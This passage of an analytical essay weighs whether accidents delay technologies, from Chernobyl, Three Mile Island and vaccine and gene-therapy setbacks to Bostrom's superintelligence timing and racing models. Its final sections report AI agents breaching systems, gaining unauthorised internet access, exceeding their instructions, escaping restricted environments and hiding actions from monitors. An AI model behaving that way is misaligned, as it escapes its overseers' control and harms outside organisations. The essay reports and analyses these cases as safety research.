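The researchers warn that the result "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a new plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than it does now. They also couldn't subtract the harm that meltdowns at the unbuilt reactors might have caused. On the other hand, they found that democracies kept old reactors running longer because they built so few new ones, and old reactors have more accidents.

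The calculation also seems to count each reactor as a plant. The 389 are reactors, but the pollution estimate is for a whole plant, which often has more than one. American plants have about 1.7 reactors each. At that ratio, 389 reactors would make about 226 plants, and the loss would be about 184 million life-years.

Economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the Chicago index is somewhat high but accepts the main conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), he writes that Chernobyl almost certainly killed many more people by increasing air pollution than it did directly. Scientific American gives an estimate of tens of thousands of radiation-induced cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, so even a small fraction of 318 million life-years would support him. But Chernobyl caused the pollution deaths only if the accident, rather than something else, stopped the reactors.

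### Three Mile Island or rising costs?

Poberejsky and Gex blame the American decline on an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The government reported no injuries, and people nearby received on average less radiation than they would normally get in two days. Even so, the undamaged reactor on the same site didn't restart until 1985, according to Physics Today.

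US regulators had been issuing about 11 reactor construction permits a year, but they issued none between 1979 and 2012. Owners eventually cancelled 42 of the 94 reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

Poberejsky and Gex estimated what would have happened without the accident by combining other countries into a statistical stand-in for the United States. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today, which would roughly triple its total. They also argue that the accident discouraged research, and that reactors would otherwise have become about three times as powerful. Nuclear power could then have supplied 94 percent of American electricity instead of 18 percent, preventing about 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution between 1979 and 2020.

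The claim about research is weak. American reactors average about one gigawatt, so reactors three times as powerful would produce about three. The largest in the world, at Taishan in China, produce about 1.7, even though China built them during a rapid expansion of nuclear power. Poberejsky and Gex rely on a sharp fall in patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources. But patent offices put reactors and nuclear power plants in two other categories, and neither fell nearly as sharply.

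The American nuclear industry was also in trouble before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before Three Mile Island, when the industry already faced serious economic obstacles. Permits peaked in 1974, and utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, a year before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that owners cancelled only three reactors during construction before the accident, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than cancelling one before construction starts, so the industry's problems did get worse after 1979. New safety rules may have been the cause, but interest rates also rose to record levels in those years.

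These dates also weaken the case for blaming Chernobyl. Tabarrok is surprised that Three Mile Island had so little effect on construction, but his graph counts operating reactors, and utilities were still finishing ones that regulators had approved in the 1970s. Regulators issued no new permits after 1979, so the supply of new American reactors was going to run out by the 1990s even without Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues nevertheless attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute 200 to Three Mile Island. These are largely the same reactors, so the two estimates of harm can't be added together. If American orders had already ended before Chernobyl, the harm attributed to it would shrink by up to 173 reactors and 141 million life-years.

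### What would separate the explanations

The effects of accidents and costs are hard to separate because accidents can provoke opposition that raises costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. A pause in construction also raises later costs because experienced builders retire and their replacements need training. A utility that cancels a reactor because it is too expensive may therefore be responding indirectly to an accident.

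Researchers could better identify the cause of the decline by studying orders and construction starts instead of operating reactors, and by comparing reactors that were half-built at the time of an accident with just-finished ones of the same design. If safety rules caused the decline, specific changes that regulators ordered should have raised the cost of the unfinished reactors. If high interest rates and weak demand caused it, utilities should have abandoned large coal plants at a similar rate. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies on the subject.

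On current evidence, the American boom was ending before either accident. The accidents probably made the decline deeper and longer, though nobody has shown how much longer.

Japan offers better evidence of a long backlash, because construction costs can't explain why reactors that were already built stood idle for more than a decade. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down all 54 of its reactors for inspection within about a year. Only 12 were operating again by February 2024, according to Poberejsky and Gex. They cite an estimate that about 23,000 premature deaths from air pollution could have been avoided between 2011 and 2017.

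### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with a strict diet and drugs. On 13 September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The trial was testing safety, and nobody expected it to cure him. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, and he died four days later.

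The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had broken several of the trial's rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the limit shortly before the injection. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to require a halt, but the researchers had continued without promptly telling the FDA. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, had founded a company that stood to profit from the research, and both he and the university held shares in it.

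In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human gene-therapy trials at Wilson's institute, and the university soon gave up running them there. Other organisations paused trials that used similar viruses. A federal review then found that researchers using this type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems among their volunteers, so the failures extended beyond Pennsylvania.

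Gene therapy research as a whole continued. In April 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with a severe inherited deficiency, the first clear success for the technology. Within three years, two of the children treated in France had developed leukaemia because the virus carrying the new gene had inserted it beside one that can cause cancer. The FDA then suspended a larger group of trials.

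American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died. Technical limits explain most of that delay better than the backlash does. In 1995, an expert panel had told the US National Institutes of Health that no gene-therapy trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients. The viruses available in 1999 either provoked the immune system or risked causing cancer, and more trials with the same viruses would not have solved either problem.

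Researchers needed better viruses, and Wilson's laboratory found some of them in the early 2000s, after he had stopped leading human trials. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, which uses one of these viruses to deliver a gene that treats a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. The halt may even have helped by sending a leading laboratory back to the search for better viruses, which it had tried to skip, though nobody knows what Wilson would have worked on otherwise. Investors also became wary, which probably delayed some companies by several years.

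### The Cutter polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contains poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that a huge trial of the vaccine had succeeded, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. It could act so quickly because the companies had already made vaccine and submitted their records.

The government's checks on the polio vaccine were limited. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), government scientists approved most batches on the basis of the manufacturers' paperwork. They tested about half the batches for live virus in cell cultures and only six in monkeys. The paperwork covered only batches that a company wanted to sell, so officials didn't learn that live virus had survived fairly often in the batches it had thrown away.

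On 25 April officials heard that a child in Chicago was paralysed after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company. Five more cases followed the next day. On 27 April the government asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour. By late May, doctors had reported 69 cases of polio among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000. The rate among people who had received other companies' vaccine was less than one per 100,000, which might have been due to chance.

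Later counts are higher because investigators found more cases, including people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child. DocsTeach's *Press Release, Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports that about 164 people were paralysed and 10 died. CDC's *We Were There* attributes more than 250 cases of polio to the vaccine.

The government recommended suspending all polio vaccination on 7 May and cleared the first batches from another manufacturer on 13 May. It announced stricter testing rules two weeks later. Supplies recovered more slowly. By 8 July the government had released about 10.8 million doses, but only 1.8 million of them since the rules changed. This may be why DocsTeach says the campaign resumed within weeks, while the CDC says vaccinations resumed in the autumn. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than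 6,000 in 1957.

The haste of April 1955 may have saved little time. Officials needed about three weeks to inspect the factories and write the new rules, and they expected the extra tests to add little to manufacturing time once companies adopted them. Doing this work before licensing the vaccine would have delayed its launch by weeks and probably avoided a suspension of similar length. Skipping it did allow several million children to get their first dose before the summer, when polio spread most. But officials had known for months that they might license the vaccine, so they could have asked for the missing records over the winter and kept most of that advantage.

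A slower backlash came through the courts. A jury found that Cutter hadn't been negligent but still had to compensate victims. Decades later, fear of such lawsuits helped persuade several companies to stop making vaccines, until Congress set up a public compensation scheme in 1986.

### Why some backlashes last longer

| Accident | Direct harm | What stopped, and for how long | Alternative at the time | Organised opponents |
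|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | About 164 paralysed, 10 dead | National vaccination, for days to months | None | Few |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known injuries | No new American construction permits until 2012 | Coal and gas | Protest groups, fossil-fuel companies |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, tens of thousands of predicted cancer cases | Growth in democracies slowed sharply and hasn't recovered | Coal and gas | Green parties, fossil-fuel companies, miners' unions |
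| Gelsinger, 1999 | One death | Trials at one institute permanently, some others briefly | Diet and drugs for his disease | Few |

The vaccine injured far more people than Three Mile Island did, so the amount of harm doesn't explain the differences in backlash. Parents in 1955 knew what polio did to children and feared it every summer, so the benefit of a vaccine was obvious to them. People don't notice nuclear power's main health benefit, which is fewer deaths from air pollution, because nobody can identify who was saved and electricity works the same way whatever produces it.

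There was also no other polio vaccine in 1955, while a country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal. Ukraine suffered the worst nuclear accident in history, at Chernobyl, and still gets more than half its electricity from reactors. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. One plausible reason is that Ukraine needed the electricity, though its government was also less open to protest in the years after the accident.

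Organised interests pushed for the polio vaccine and against nuclear power. The charity that had paid for the polio trial had already ordered millions of doses for schoolchildren and wanted them used. No industry stood to gain if polio continued. Nuclear power threatened coal companies and miners, and it already had determined opponents in the environmental movement.

Officials could also blame the polio cases on one company, and the other manufacturers' safety records supported that explanation. A similar argument didn't protect nuclear power. Chernobyl's reactor design was used only in the Soviet bloc, but Western countries still turned against their own reactors, perhaps because the public had no simple figures like the polio rates to show that those reactors were safer. Money mattered as well, since a vaccine maker can restart production in weeks, while an investor in a reactor has to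 trust that the rules will hold for a decade.

Self-driving cars resemble nuclear power in some of these respects. Most of their safety benefit is statistical, people can keep driving themselves, and taxi drivers have a strong reason to oppose them. But passengers enjoy the service directly, and a company can add cars a few at a time. There are too few accidents to compare for anyone to tell which of these features matters most.

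Shortcuts that save six months, after subtracting the time spent on rework, delay a technology on average if they add more than a 2.5 percent chance of a 20-year setback. If an accident would delay it by only a month, about as long as polio vaccination was suspended, the shortcuts save time even if an accident is certain, although people are still hurt.

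## Speed, incidents and pauses at AI laboratories

Some people argue for faster AI much as Templeton argues for faster self-driving cars. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure diseases and reverse ageing. It could also kill everyone. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die fairly soon without a dangerous operation, and must decide whether and when to have it.

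### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts the years of life that people alive today can expect. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching superintelligence now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if:

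(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the chance of failure is below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on success giving people 1,400 years. If it gave them only 60 years, the chance of failure would have to be below 33 percent.

A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom works out the best launch date. Let m be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), k the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The best delay in years is then:

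(1 ÷ r) × ln[x(m + r) ÷ (m − k)]

If the result is zero or less, launching at once gives the longest expected life. The formula produces these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

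If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the delay also loses about 2 percent. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, which is why the best delay is only eight months. Waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths when safety work is very slow, and a long delay is unnecessary when it is very fast because the risk soon becomes small.

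Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. People should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries matter less to them, or if they value each additional year less than the one before. A large improvement in the quality of life favours an earlier launch. Giving priority to the worst off also favours launching earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and can't wait as long.

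He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In that case, he argues, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the developer should choose the launch date based on the results rather than fix it in advance.

The model's death rate is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of eight billion, not 2.5 percent. The model gets 2.5 percent by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting is better under the same formula until the risk is down to about 6 percent, instead of about 19 percent. The 6 percent threshold would rise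 somewhat during a long wait, as today's population aged.

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that x could stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. On the second reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would pass the first test, because the average would be 42 years, though hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom's later versions reduce this problem by counting extra years for less. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

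The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so counting them would greatly strengthen the case for delay. Bostrom acknowledges in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this question for later work, which he might never do. Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom's reading fits what Bostrom recommends before the system exists, but not the pause he recommends afterwards.

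### Why the car calculation doesn't carry over

Templeton's calculation works because a test fleet drives few miles, which limits the harm however faulty the software is. A very capable AI system may have no such limit. Its developer can run many copies at once, and a copy that reaches the internet can affect people uninvolved in the test. The laboratories also want AI to design its own successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear such systems could quickly exceed people's ability to control them. If the experts are right, a single failure during development could harm everyone.

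Each additional percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million more expected deaths among people alive today, more than the 62 million people who die each year. Bringing superintelligence forward by a year would therefore lose more lives than it saved if it raised extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even if superintelligence ended all other deaths on the day it arrived. Engineers can count car crashes because they are common, but nobody knows how to measure such a small difference in extinction risk.

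Engineers can learn from a crash and correct the whole fleet, but no one would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone. The benefits would never come, so the delay D in the formula for net time gained would be infinite.

None of the incidents of 2026 came close to that, but they did show that a laboratory can't count on its tests staying contained. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Isolation and monitoring serve the same purpose in an AI laboratory as a safety driver in a test car, and if they fail, outsiders bear the risk.

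### The racing model

Several companies are competing to build AI, whereas Bostrom treats the launch date as if one person could choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

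A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity e between them rises. It also falls when μ is small, because capability then differs little between teams and taking risks is the easiest way to get ahead.

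Knowing more usually makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the best team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. A leader far in front can take every precaution, but one with a rival close behind can't. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

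| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Additional teams then make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

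The model can't show that corner-cutting saves time, because that assumption is built into its score, c − s. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.1 always raises its score by 0.1. It never has to redo work, and no accident stops it before the finish.

The model's results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose rework and stoppages use up half of what a team gains by cutting corners. The score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect on the teams' choices as doubling μ. Two hostile teams then move from the first row of the table to the last. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent if everyone knows all the capabilities, and from 50 percent to zero if nobody knows any. If rework and stoppages used up the whole gain, no team would have a reason to cut corners.

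A team's willingness to take safety risks depends on how much time it believes they will save. A company that underestimates how much work it will have to redo will cut corners even when this slows it down. Convincing evidence that shortcuts lose time could therefore reduce the danger even without an agreement between rivals.

Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. With capabilities so close and fairly well known, the model would predict few precautions. Yet the two leading laboratories both stopped some of their work that summer.

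### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking ability. In response, it stopped using its most advanced models in any research where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume one task at a time.

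For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work.

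Only part of the summer's delay came from the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's safety policy required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It would have needed some of those safeguards even without the attack.

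OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It hasn't said when it paused the run, but the attack took place in mid-July, so the pause lasted at most about seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September.

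The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presents the pause as following from that disclosure, but the dates and OpenAI's later account suggest that the research model was the reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies whose sites were searched, said the agents had obtained no non-public information from it.

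OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic stopped only some tests and training environments, not all training.

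| Company | What it stopped | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Largest planned training run | At most seven weeks, until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, varying by task | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
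| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, riskier training environments | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Poor results in internal tests |

These periods overlap, so they can't be added up to give a total delay. They also don't measure the same thing. A company that pauses training can still write software, analyse results and sell the models it has. On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation to describe new always-on agents powered by the model.

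### Political reaction

The incidents put pressure on the laboratories, but the laboratories decided for themselves when to stop and restart. No American regulator licenses the training of AI models as California licenses driverless cars, so no agency had a permit to withdraw. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House that it planned to delay Astra.

Some official actions followed directly from the summer's incidents, but others had begun earlier and should not be counted as part of a backlash. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.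 New York had settled its law on advanced AI by the spring of 2026, although the law takes effect only in January 2027.

President Trump refused to slow the industry down, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he considers fears about AI overblown, according to the Los Angeles Times. A few days earlier he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. On 29 September, just after that month's pause, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

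Most of the new rules came from the laboratories. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff must pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune. OpenAI also asked California to extend its law on advanced AI, SB 53, to require developers to monitor their models during training. That would make rivals take precautions that OpenAI had already adopted. In the racing model's terms, it would stop them from getting ahead by choosing a lower safety level.

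Nuclear power declined over decades, so a few months is too short a time to rule out a serious backlash against AI. Nobody has reported any deaths from the incidents of 2026, so they don't show how governments would respond if an AI system killed someone.

### Did the incidents make AI arrive later?

OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, and its largest run may have lost almost twice that much time. It is uncertain how much this delayed Astra's release, because OpenAI hadn't announced a date before it began to delay the model.

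Much of the lost time went to rework. Before July, OpenAI monitored its coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards that already protected its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had therefore omitted a safety measure it knew about from the test that went wrong. That meets half of the definition of corner-cutting. The other half is doing so to save time or money, and the company hasn't explained whether that was its reason or whether it misjudged which runs were dangerous.

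Adding the safeguards earlier would also have taken engineers' time, but OpenAI could have done it gradually while training continued. Uber was in much the same position after the Tempe crash. OpenAI's repairs took weeks instead of months, partly because the company could restart each piece of work as soon as it was secure.

The first repairs weren't enough, since a model got onto the internet again in September. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and discovered software flaws that nobody had reported, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. The pause therefore produced useful research, some of which will protect other companies.

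More stoppages seem likely, and OpenAI itself expects to have to pause again. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the repairs.

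Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20 percent as much as the work being monitored. If the company had a fixed amount of computing power, monitored work that used to take ten weeks would now take twelve. The attack didn't cause that slowdown, because a laboratory that had monitored everything from the beginning would have worked at the slower pace all along. The 20 percent is therefore better evidence that skipping precautions saves time while nothing goes wrong.

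The case that risk-taking paid off starts with Astra. OpenAI released the model, its most capable, about seven weeks after the attack. Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with more than $40 billion in an August report. The figures are uncertain, but nothing suggests that customers left. The ability that made Astra dangerous also helped to sell it, because OpenAI regards helping companies prevent attacks as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

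OpenAI also used the attack to build a test of whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. But these are the company's own results, and the poor performance of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests that the improvement didn't carry over reliably.

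Both readings depend on how much time OpenAI saved before July by leaving some of its research unmonitored, which no outsider knows. Despite the attack, this was faster overall than taking more care only if it saved more than the six or seven weeks OpenAI may then have lost. The incidents show that D, the delay an accident causes, was a matter of weeks for these companies in 2026. That is shorter than any of the longer stoppages in the car industry, but there was no catastrophe that year.

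Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of how much good the pauses would have to do to be worthwhile. About 4.3 million people die in 25 days. Suppose the pauses delayed superintelligence by the full 25 days, and that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm of pausing. Even then, the pauses would save more lives than the delay would lose if they lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 1,900.
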